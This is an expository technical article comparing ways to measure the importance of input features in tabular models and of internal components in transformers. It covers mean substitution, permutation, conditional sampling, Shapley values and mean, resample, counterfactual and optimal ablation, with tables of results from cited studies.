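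Hooker and Mentch compared the permutation ranks in their test case with the coefficients. For the same case, Borgonovo and colleagues compare scores with twice the total index, which for each of the two correlated features is 0.167 without correlation and 0.033 with it. By that standard, the correlated pair should rank below the feature with a coefficient of 0.5, which scores 0.044.

With ordinary permutation, the correlated pair's scores rose in random forests but stayed close to 0.167 in linear models and neural networks. The networks' inflated ranks in the earlier study may therefore depend on how the researchers trained them. With either restriction, linear models and networks gave nearly correct scores, and the forests' scores varied more.

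The team also tried two indices based on small changes to a feature within narrow intervals. One gave values and ranks far from the standard. The other gave the correlated pair the same scores as the independent features with equal coefficients, so it matched the coefficients rather than the standard.

Extrapolation had a larger effect in the Boston Housing data, which has 506 entries and 13 features. In a linear regression with a product term for every pair of features, shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so the model would have done better by predicting the average value for every house. The score fell to about 0.7 with restricted permutation, but only to 54 with knockoffs.

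SHAP had the same problem with this model. It gave the property-tax rate a score of $448,000 for a house that the model valued at $6,000, because the model's predictions for some of the altered inputs were as extreme as −$1 million. The random forest's scores changed much less, because a forest averages outcomes from its training data and can't predict a value outside their range.

### Estimating a conditional distribution

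Conditional sampling requires an estimate of the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones. The simplest approach assumes a joint normal distribution, which needs only means, variances and covariances. For a home with a floor area of 2, it draws room counts from a normal distribution with mean 1.8 and variance 0.19. A copula model allows skewed or bounded features but still assumes a particular form of dependence.

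Errors in the estimate change the scores. If the analyst estimates the correlation as 0.8 instead of 0.9, the estimated conditional mean becomes 1.6 and the estimated leftover variance becomes 0.36. The conditional-mean score rises only from 0.19 to 0.20, but the conditional-sampling score rises from 0.38 to 0.56. An estimate of 0.95 would lower the conditional-sampling score to 0.29. An error in the conditional mean can only raise the conditional-mean score, because the true conditional mean gives the smallest squared error.

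An empirical method avoids assuming a shape for the distribution by drawing the removed feature's value from training cases that resemble the case in question on the kept features. The analyst has to decide how similar those cases must be. A very narrow neighbourhood may contain only the case itself, so removing the feature changes nothing, and a very wide one turns the method into marginal sampling.

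Generative models, such as variational autoencoders, learn to produce plausible values for any set of missing features. They can capture complicated dependence between features, but they need training, and a poorly fitted model gives poor samples. An analyst can also avoid modeling the distribution of the missing features and predict the original model's output directly from the kept features, with a surrogate model or with a separate regression for each set of features.

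*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* compared these approaches on real data. Its error measure is the average squared difference between the model's full prediction and the estimated average prediction with some features removed. Even a perfect estimate has an error above zero, because the removed features carry information. The next table gives results for the abalone (a shellfish) dataset, where the average correlation between features is 0.89, and the wine dataset, where it is 0.20.

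| Estimator | Abalone | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 8.68 | 0.145 |
| Joint normal distribution | 1.35 | 0.118 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.22 | 0.107 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.18 | 0.093 |
| Separate random forests | 1.24 | 0.071 |

For the strongly correlated abalone features, almost any method that modeled the dependence did far better than ignoring it, and the choice between those methods mattered much less. On the wine data, the forests probably did best because the model being explained was also a random forest. The paper recommends an estimator that resembles the model. In a separate simulation with normal data, methods that assume a normal or similar distribution were the most accurate, but they became notably less accurate when the data followed a different distribution.

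### Shapley values with the mean as baseline

The scores so far measure the effect of removing one feature while all the others stay in place. Shapley values also include what a feature contributes when others are absent, because they average over every order in which features can be added. With a mean baseline, the analyst starts with all features at their means, restores them one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. Sundararajan and Najmi call this general method Baseline Shapley and prove that it is the only one with a certain set of desirable properties.

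The table shows the effect on the home at (2, 1.8), with a model that adds the two features.

| Method | Floor area | Room count |
|---|---|---|
| Mean substitution, one at a time | 2 | 1.8 |
| Shapley value, mean baseline | 2 | 1.8 |
| Conditional sampling, one at a time | 0.38 | 0 |
| Shapley value, conditional sampling | 2.09 | 1.71 |

In a linear model with a mean baseline, the order in which features are added doesn't affect their scores, so averaging over orders leaves the scores unchanged. With conditional sampling, averaging changes them substantially. The feature added first receives nearly all the credit because it also supplies most of the information in the other, and each feature comes first in half the orders. The two Shapley methods therefore nearly agree here, although the one-at-a-time scores differed widely.

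With a mean baseline, the order in which features are removed does matter when the features interact. If the model multiplies the two features instead, its output for this home is 3.6, and setting either feature to its mean of 0 lowers the output to 0. Replacing one feature at a time with its mean therefore gives each a score of 3.6, which counts the interaction twice. The Shapley values are 1.8 each.

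With a mean baseline, the scores also don't depend on how an analyst codes a yes-or-no feature. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes this point about gender in a linear model. Suppose 30% of homes have a garage and a garage adds 20,000 to the price. For a home with a garage, the mean baseline gives a score of 20,000 × 0.7 = 14,000, whether a garage is coded as 1 or as 0. With a zero baseline, the score would be 20,000 if a garage is coded as 1 and 0 if it is coded as 0.

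Shapley values still have the extrapolation problem, because computing them requires running the model on many mixtures of real and replaced values. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) demonstrates this with a model whose slope changes at zero. The feature *x*₁ is standard normal, and *x*₂ is 1 when *x*₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, the output could be *x*₁ when *x*₁ is below zero and 2*x*₁ when it is above. A regression can represent this as *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂, and a decision tree can split first on *x*₂ and then on *x*₁.

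The two models agree on every possible case but not on impossible ones, such as *x*₁ = −2 with *x*₂ = 1. The regression extrapolates linearly to −4, while the tree predicts about 0, the lowest value it learned for that branch. The next table gives the Shapley value of *x*₂ for the case *x*₁ = −2, *x*₂ = 0.

| Removal scheme | Regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 0.30 | −0.90 |
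| Mean baseline | 0.50 | −1.00 |

The sign depends on the type of model under both schemes, and the mean baseline makes the disagreement slightly larger. A tree that never split on *x*₂ could fit the data equally well, and *x*₂ would then have a score of 0.

Rozenfeld's remedy is to draw replacement values only from similar cases. For French motor insurance data, he explained each driver's predicted claims by comparison with drivers of the same age, because young drivers rarely have the low accident-record score that rewards a long record without accidents. This substantially changed the importance of the accident-record score and left that of most other features about the same. For mean substitution, the equivalent is the average among drivers of the same age. Age then receives no importance score. To assign it one, Rozenfeld has to assume that age affects the accident record and not the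 reverse.

### Measured differences on real data

Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, compared Shapley values for floor area under several removal schemes, using a model of house prices in King County, Washington. To put the values on a common scale, they took 500 random pairs of homes and divided the difference in Shapley value by the difference in floor area, which gives a value per square foot.

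| Removal scheme | Average value per square foot |
|---|---|
| Zero | $95 |
| Mean | $149 |
| Uniform draws across the feature's range | $170 |
| Marginal sampling, all training data | $172 |
| Marginal sampling, summarized training data | $260 |
| Conditional sampling | $234 |

In a linear model, the zero, mean, uniform and marginal schemes would all give the coefficient of floor area. The differences between them therefore come from nonlinearity and interactions in the model, or from errors in the calculation. The score from mean substitution was 13% below the score from marginal sampling, much closer than the score from zero substitution. Conditional sampling gave a score 36% above that of marginal sampling, probably because a large floor area also indicates other features that raise the price.

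Individual results varied a lot around these averages. The standard deviations were all above $200, and for one house of 1,360 square feet, floor area received −$97,000 under marginal sampling and −$316,000 under conditional sampling. The two versions of marginal sampling also differed from each other by more than marginal sampling differed from conditional sampling. To save time, the second version replaces the training data with a small number of typical cases, and this shortcut can affect the scores as much as the choice of scheme does.

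In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues tested the schemes on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model used only 12 features, so they could train a separate one for every subset of features and use the resulting explanations as a reference. For default values, they used the mean for continuous features and the most common category for the others.

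Across 256 people, explanations using default values or uniform draws differed greatly from the reference. A surrogate trained to handle missing features came closest on average but occasionally made large errors, and marginal sampling was sometimes competitive with it. Because the comparison measures how well each scheme approximates refitting, it counts against mean substitution only if the analyst wants to know what a model could predict without the feature.

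The same team's results on global scores are more favourable to mean substitution. Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of features and checked whether the total score of a subset's features predicted the model's performance. The table gives the correlations for the three datasets on which they tested mean substitution. SAGE, their own method, applies Shapley values to the loss.

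| Method | Bike rentals | Breast cancer genes | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean substitution | 0.980 | 0.849 | 0.482 |
| Permutation | 0.980 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
| Refitting without one feature | 0.965 | −0.037 | −0.454 |
| SAGE | 0.982 | 0.861 | 0.487 |

Mean substitution and permutation performed almost identically, and neither was far behind SAGE. Refitting failed on the gene and digit datasets because they have many overlapping features, so every score is close to zero and the ranking is mostly noise. For those datasets, it would be better to refit after removing groups of related features.

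Refitting is more informative when an analyst has few features and wants to know which ones to keep. Hooker and Mentch trained a forest to predict hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it without retraining the forest, but low when they shuffled it and retrained. An analyst using the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, even though the other features could make up for losing temperature better than for losing the year.

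### Computing cost

The next table gives the cost of a global score for one feature, on a dataset of *n* cases.

| Removal scheme | Runs of the original model | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean substitution | *n* | None |
| Permutation, *K* shuffles | *K* × *n* | None |
| Conditional mean | *n* | A regression to predict the feature |
| Conditional sampling, *K* draws | *K* × *n* | A model of the conditional distribution |
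| Refitting | None | A new model, then *n* runs of it |

Shapley values multiply the computation required, because *d* features have 2*ᵈ* subsets. For each subset and each case being explained, mean substitution takes one model run, while marginal sampling takes one run per background case. Exact refitting requires training a separate model for each subset, or 16,384 models for 14 features.

Xu and colleagues timed several ways of explaining a model's prediction for one house. A zero baseline took 0.08 seconds, marginal sampling took 1.83 and conditional sampling took 1.71. A mean baseline should take as long as the zero baseline because only the replacement values differ. Conditional sampling has to do more work than marginal sampling in principle, so its slightly shorter time probably reflects the software and settings.

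### Refitting without training

Refitting on small and medium-sized datasets takes much less computation with tabular foundation models. One of them, TabPFN, is a transformer pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It takes training cases with their outcomes, along with new cases, and returns predictions in a single pass without changing its weights. To refit without a feature, an analyst deletes its column and runs TabPFN again.

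*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses TabPFN to estimate conditional averages. For every subset of features, TabPFN receives the kept columns and predicts the output of the model being explained. If it predicted the actual outcomes instead, the same procedure would produce ordinary refitting scores.

On a version of the abalone data with eight features, TabPFN processed all the subsets in about four minutes, compared with nearly 12 hours for the best earlier method, and its error was 3.3% lower. The times aren't strictly comparable because TabPFN ran on a GPU and the earlier method on a CPU. A faster TabPFN setting took just over a minute with almost no loss of accuracy. On a diabetes dataset with ten features, that setting processed 1,024 subsets in about four minutes, about a quarter of a second each.

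TabPFN did less well when the model being explained was built from trees. On the wine data, its error was between 0.129 and 0.145, about twice that of separate random forests and little or no better than marginal sampling, though the paper describes it as slightly worse than tree-based estimators for such models.

Deleting a column also worked far better than leaving it in and marking its values as missing. On the seven-feature abalone data, separate runs with the columns deleted had an error of about 1.14. The versions that marked values as missing, using a single table of complete training cases, had errors of about 5 or more. The researchers think the artificial training data rarely contained entire columns of missing values. Adding examples with missing columns to the table reduced the error to about 1.2, much as training on ablated data helps an ordinary model.

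*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) aims to avoid even these repeated runs by building Shapley value estimation into the foundation model, so that it produces predictions and feature scores together.

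## Mean ablation of components inside neural networks

An analyst can also replace values inside a neural network, such as the output of a neuron, an attention head or a layer. Retraining the network without, for example, one attention head is of little use because the other heads would also change. Researchers instead keep the weights fixed and replace the component's output. In mean ablation, they replace it with its average.

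### Recording and inserting the average

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Attention heads move information between positions, and MLP blocks, which are small networks, process each position separately. Each component reads the residual stream and adds its output to it.

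Mean ablation of a component works as follows:

1. Choose a reference dataset of prompts.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the component's output.
3. Average the outputs, usually separately for each token position.
4. Run the model on a new prompt and write the average in place of the component's output.
5. Let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the final prediction with the original one.

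Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so mean ablation replaces a component with a fixed bias, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. For an attention head in GPT-2 small, this means replacing about 197,000 weights with the head's average output, a vector of 768 numbers. García-Carrasco and colleagues used such replacements to shrink the model for single tasks, removing up to 82.77% of its parameters.

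The reference dataset determines what the ablation removes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean ablation removes information that varies across the dataset and preserves what is constant. A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), where the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". If every reference prompt has this form, the average still encodes that a name comes next, but not which name. Averaging over ordinary web text would remove both pieces of information.

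Averaging by position can go wrong when prompts differ in length. If only one prompt has a 21st token, the average at position 21 is that prompt's own value, so ablating the component there changes nothing for that prompt. If five prompts are that long, each still supplies a fifth of the average.

Li and Janson (2024) avoided this problem in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They averaged over 20,000 IOI prompts and used a single average for all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onward.

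### Zero, resample and counterfactual ablation

The main alternatives differ in the value they insert.

| Method | Value inserted |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another prompt, chosen at random |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its output on a matched prompt without the relevant information |

Zero ablation removes a component's average output along with its variation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. Later layers rely on the 100, so setting the output to zero could badly damage the predictions, even though the head carries no information about the input. In the small transformer the paper studies, mean ablation of the first layer's heads raised the mean squared error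 only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls mean ablation a partial answer to the unusual internal values that zero ablation can create.

Zero ablation is still useful for finding out what happens when an attention head is removed entirely. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, uses it for that purpose, partly because its variants of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

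Resample ablation is marginal sampling inside the network. It always inserts a value that the component produced on some input, but that input may be a very different sentence. Counterfactual ablation reduces this difference by changing as little of the prompt as possible. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, researchers replace the names with other random names and keep the rest of the sentence unchanged.

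Suitable pairs of prompts don't always exist. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and the same sentence with "not" inserted. The extra word shifts every later token by one position, so the recorded value for "a" would replace the value for "city". The replacement value also depends on the original prompt, so it can still contain information about that prompt.

Sometimes the choice of replacement value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a model that learns from examples to give sums that are one too high. Whether the heads responsible were zero-ablated, mean-ablated or given values from matching ordinary sums, accuracy on the altered task fell to 0% and accuracy on ordinary addition rose to 100%. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) found no significant difference between zero and mean ablation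 in a vision transformer, where the loss in performance depended almost entirely on which neurons were ablated.

### Components that nearly determine one another

Critics of mean substitution for input features often object that it creates off-distribution inputs. Li and Janson argue that this objection often makes little sense inside a network. A neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement produces a combination of activations that never occurs.

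The Mahalanobis distance shows how extreme this gets. If the other values in a layer linearly predict a share *R*² of a neuron's variance, setting the neuron to its mean raises the average squared distance from the data by

*R*²/(1 − *R*²) − 1.

This is about 3.3 for floor area and room count, where *R*² = 0.81, and 998 when *R*² = 0.999. A test that flags nearly every ablation can't help a researcher choose between them. Conditional sampling doesn't help either, because it would restore the neuron's original value and give almost every neuron a score of zero.

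Whether later layers respond to the unusual combination matters more. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless departures from pernicious ones. For example, raising one neuron's activation by 1 and lowering another's by 1 is harmless if the next layer depends only on their sum. A pernicious departure activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, though the output may still be the one the researcher expected.

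Grant and colleagues also prove that, for almost any shape of data, swapping single coordinates between real internal states will eventually produce an unreal state. If the states fill a disc of radius *r*, combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disc. Mean ablation would keep every state inside the disc, because it sets a coordinate to its value at the centre. If the states formed a ring, mean ablation would move most of them into the empty middle.

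Researchers can't yet reliably tell the two kinds of departure apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that this is hard because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

### Changes in the normalization scale

Transformers normalize the residual stream before a component processes it, dividing it by a number proportional to its length. Replacing one component's output with its mean changes that length, which also rescales the other components' contributions.

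Let *A* be the component's output and *B* the rest of the residual stream. If *B* stays the same, mean ablation lowers the average squared length by

variance of *A* + 2 × covariance of *A* and *B*,

with each term summed over the entries of the vector. Resample ablation restores the variance of *A*, so it lowers the average by the covariance term alone. Components often push in similar directions, which makes the covariance positive and the new scale *S*′ smaller than *S*. Dividing by a smaller number amplifies what remains.

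Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out the effect on the logit of the correct next token, which is its score before the model converts scores to probabilities. A component's direct effect is the part of this logit that comes straight from its output. For a component in the last layer,

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

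Suppose the original logit is 15, the ablation removes a head's direct effect of 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 for 90.66% of those tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They estimate that normalization may account for 30% of self-repair, a network's tendency to compensate for an ablated component.

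Other components can also compensate for the ablated ones. In GPT-2 small, three heads do much of the copying of the correct name in the IOI task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three changed the model's margin for the correct name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Ablating the backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

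Gong and colleagues looked for such backups by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed, and picking out heads whose effect was larger with the main heads gone. This method scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Freezing the normalization scale made the signal clearer, so changes in that scale don't explain it.

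### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a prediction. The first is deletion, where the model loses information it needs. In spoofing, the replacement inserts false information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or may contradict what the other components carry.

Their example is a classifier with two inputs, *x* and *x*′, and two labels. It relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart, and it assigns probability 1 to the correct label for each. A model that lost the component's information and handled the gap sensibly would give each label a probability of 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original prediction would then be ln 2, or about 0.69. Inserting the component's value for *x*′ while the model processes *x* makes it assign probability 1 to the wrong label, so the divergence is infinite.

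Spoofing doesn't require an off-distribution state, since the value for *x*′ is a normal one. An unusual value causes no spoofing if later layers respond to it as they would to the original.

Mean ablation can also spoof. Suppose the component outputs 1 for *x* and −1 for *x*′, which occur equally often, and later layers turn an output *a* into log odds of 10*a* − 5 for the first label.

| Value inserted | Probability of first label | Average loss |
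|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 0.7% | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.67 |

With the mean substituted, the model assigns a probability of almost 1 to the input being *x*′, whatever the input is. Neither constant carries any information about the actual input, so the extra loss of 1.80 comes from spoofing.

### When the mean is the best constant

For squared error, the mean is the best constant if the rest of the model is linear in the component. Li and Janson state this result for an output of the form

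*MA* + *b*,

where *A* is the component's output, *M* is a matrix of weights and *b* is everything else. Both *M* and *b* can vary between prompts, but *M* has to be independent of *A*.

Replacing *A* with a constant *a* changes the output by *M*(*a* − *A*), because *b* cancels. The squared error is therefore

(*a* − *A*)ᵀ*M*ᵀ*M*(*a* − *A*).

Since *M* is independent of *A*, its average can be taken separately. Let *Q* be the average of *M*ᵀ*M*, and let *μ* be the mean of *A*. Writing *a* − *A* as (*a* − *μ*) − (*A* − *μ*) and multiplying out gives a cross term that averages to zero, because *A* − *μ* does. What remains is

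average loss = (*a* − *μ*)ᵀ*Q*(*a* − *μ*) + average of (*A* − *μ*)ᵀ*Q*(*A* − *μ*).

The second term doesn't depend on *a*. The first is never negative and is zero at *a* = *μ*, so no constant does better than the mean. With a single number instead of a vector, this is the first section's formula for the global score in a linear model.

The independence condition is easy to break, since every component in a network responds to the same prompt. Suppose *A* is 0 or 1 equally often, and later layers multiply it by 1 on prompts where it is 0 and by 3 on prompts where it is 1. An error in *A* then adds nine times as much to the squared loss on prompts where *A* is 1. The best constant to substitute for *A* is 0.9, which gives an average loss of 0.45, compared with 1.25 for the mean of 0.5.

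### Searching for the optimal constant

Li and Janson's optimal ablation searches directly for the best constant, without assuming linearity. Let *g*(*a*) be the average loss over the task's prompts when the component always outputs *a*. The optimal constant *a*\* minimizes *g*. It has no general formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the constant *a*\*, which minimizes *g*. The replacement *R* may be random, as in resample ablation. Because *R* is independent of the prompt, the distribution of prompts is the same whatever value *R* takes, so the expected loss when *R* equals *a* is *g*(*a*). The overall expected loss is the average of *g*(*R*), which is at least *g*(*a*\*) because *g* is never lower than that.

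Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which *R* never varies. Counterfactual ablation isn't covered, because its replacement depends on the prompt.

Li and Janson conclude that any loss above that of the optimal constant comes from spoofing, since the optimal constant deletes just as much information. Some spoofing can remain even with the optimal constant, because a component that always sends a strong, exact signal may have no value that later layers treat as "unknown".

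### The test on GPT-2

Li and Janson tested six ablation methods on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, separately ablating each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. The loss gap is the average divergence between the model's original and ablated predictions. One of the methods, counterfactual mean ablation, replaces a component's output with its average over prompts with changed names.

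| Method | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as share of this gap, median | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was a third of the gap under mean ablation, but the average gap under optimal ablation was about a twelfth of the average under mean ablation. A few components with very large gaps under mean ablation must account for much of the difference between these ratios.

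The proof guarantees that optimal ablation has the smallest gap among the methods that ignore the prompt. The rank correlations are more informative because the fitting does not force them to be high. Optimal ablation's ordering of the components was closer to counterfactual ablation's than the orderings from mean and resample ablation, which were about equally close. This favours optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard, which Li and Janson argue it is for tasks with well-matched prompts.

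They also applied the methods to circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour, and it is tested by ablating everything else. They represented GPT-2 small as a network with 32,491 connections. For circuits of 1,000 connections, optimal ablation gave a loss 62% lower than mean ablation and 32% lower than counterfactual ablation.

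The methods also gave different results for the IOI circuit that Wang and co-workers worked out by hand in 2022. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-made circuit's. Under the other methods, automatic searches found smaller circuits with losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson consider the hand-made circuit sound and attribute its poor scores under those methods to spoofing.

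### Objections to a fitted constant

A circuit could also do well because the fitted constants help it. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation might bring out mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a network would waste capacity by keeping many spare mechanisms, but the backup heads in GPT-2 show that at least some networks do keep spare mechanisms.

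Li and Janson fit one constant for each component and use it for all of that component's connections, partly because a separate constant for each connection might give the model extra computing capacity.

A constant fitted to minimize average loss also mainly fits the common cases. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. In one of their IOI test sets, GPT-2 small made only 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, so a constant could fit the errors poorly and barely raise the average loss. The table gives the percentage of the model's errors that each circuit reproduced. The docstring task is to predict the next argument name in a description of a Python function. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning are automatic search methods.

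| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, by hand | 15.2 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| IOI, ACDC | 11.8 | 24.8 | 8.1 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 41.7 | 51.4 | 44.0 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 11.4 | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| Docstring, by hand | 35.8 | 38.9 | 42.5 |

Optimal ablation reproduced fewer errors than mean ablation for two of the circuits and more for the other three, so its fitted constant isn't consistently worse than the mean. Resample ablation's lead on IOI is partly an artefact of the test having only two names to choose between. When the full model picks the wrong name, a circuit reproduces that error whenever it also picks wrongly. With resample ablation, the hand-made circuit also picked the wrong name on about 9% of the prompts that the full model got right, compared with 0.5% under mean ablation.

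Most of the missing errors instead arose because the hand-made circuit left out some heads at particular token positions. When Zhang and colleagues restored these heads but kept mean ablation, the share of errors the circuit reproduced on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit's high accuracy had concealed these missing parts of the mechanism.

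### Comparisons since 2024

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that explain language models, compared circuits found with different replacement values. All the circuits below come from the same search method, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients. The score measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's across a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better.

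| Task and model | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Counterfactual ablation did best, but the benchmark also uses counterfactual values to test the circuits, which gives it an advantage Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. They avoided this problem by using a small model they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. They scored each method on how well it identified the true connections, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual ablation 0.73. Evidence from one artificial model isn't conclusive, but it gives no reason to prefer optimal ablation's fitted constant to the mean.

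The comparison doesn't test optimal ablation at its best, because Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants beforehand to save computing time, whereas Li and Janson fit them together with the circuit. Even then, fitting was impractical for the larger models, while mean ablation needs only one pass over the reference prompts.

A circuit that works with one kind of replacement can fail completely with another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections and tests the resulting circuits using counterfactual values as replacements. With mean ablation instead, the docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B had an accuracy of 0.92. Sensitivity to the kind of replacement seemed to grow with the number of connections ablated.

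Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that no two of seven earlier circuit studies used the same ablation procedure. They argue that the procedure partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. A researcher should therefore report the replacement value, the reference dataset and the token positions along with the circuit's score.

Broader conclusions can be less sensitive to the choice of ablation method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation to test circuits for six tasks in five models, and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, chosen with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating circuits for other tasks. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks,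 but typically less than 5% of the neurons in one example's circuit belonged to the circuit for the task as a whole.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal vector as a combination of many learned features, most of which are zero on any given token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept, so that ablating it removes only that concept.

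For a rarely active feature, mean and zero ablation are almost the same. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens and averages 10 when active, its mean over all tokens is 0.1. Mean ablation then reduces a typical activation by 99%, from 10 to 0.1, and raises the feature from 0 to 0.1 on all other tokens. The methods differ more for features that are active most of the time. They also differ more when the analyst replaces thousands of features at once, because many small averages can add up to a large vector.

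The autoencoder introduces another error because it reconstructs the original vector imperfectly. Grant and colleagues found that reconstructed vectors had a measurably different distribution from the natural ones, even before any ablation. An analyst should therefore compare the ablated reconstruction with the unablated one, because comparing it with the original network would add the reconstruction error to the feature's score.

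It is also uncertain whether these features are better units to ablate than neurons. Mueller and colleagues used counterfactual values to test how well different units isolate a concept, such as the answer to a multiple-choice science question. In Gemma-2, swapping the values of selected neurons had the predicted effect in 82% of cases, averaged over layers, compared with 70% for selected autoencoder features. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits built from learned features also fail to be both consistent across examples and specific to a task.
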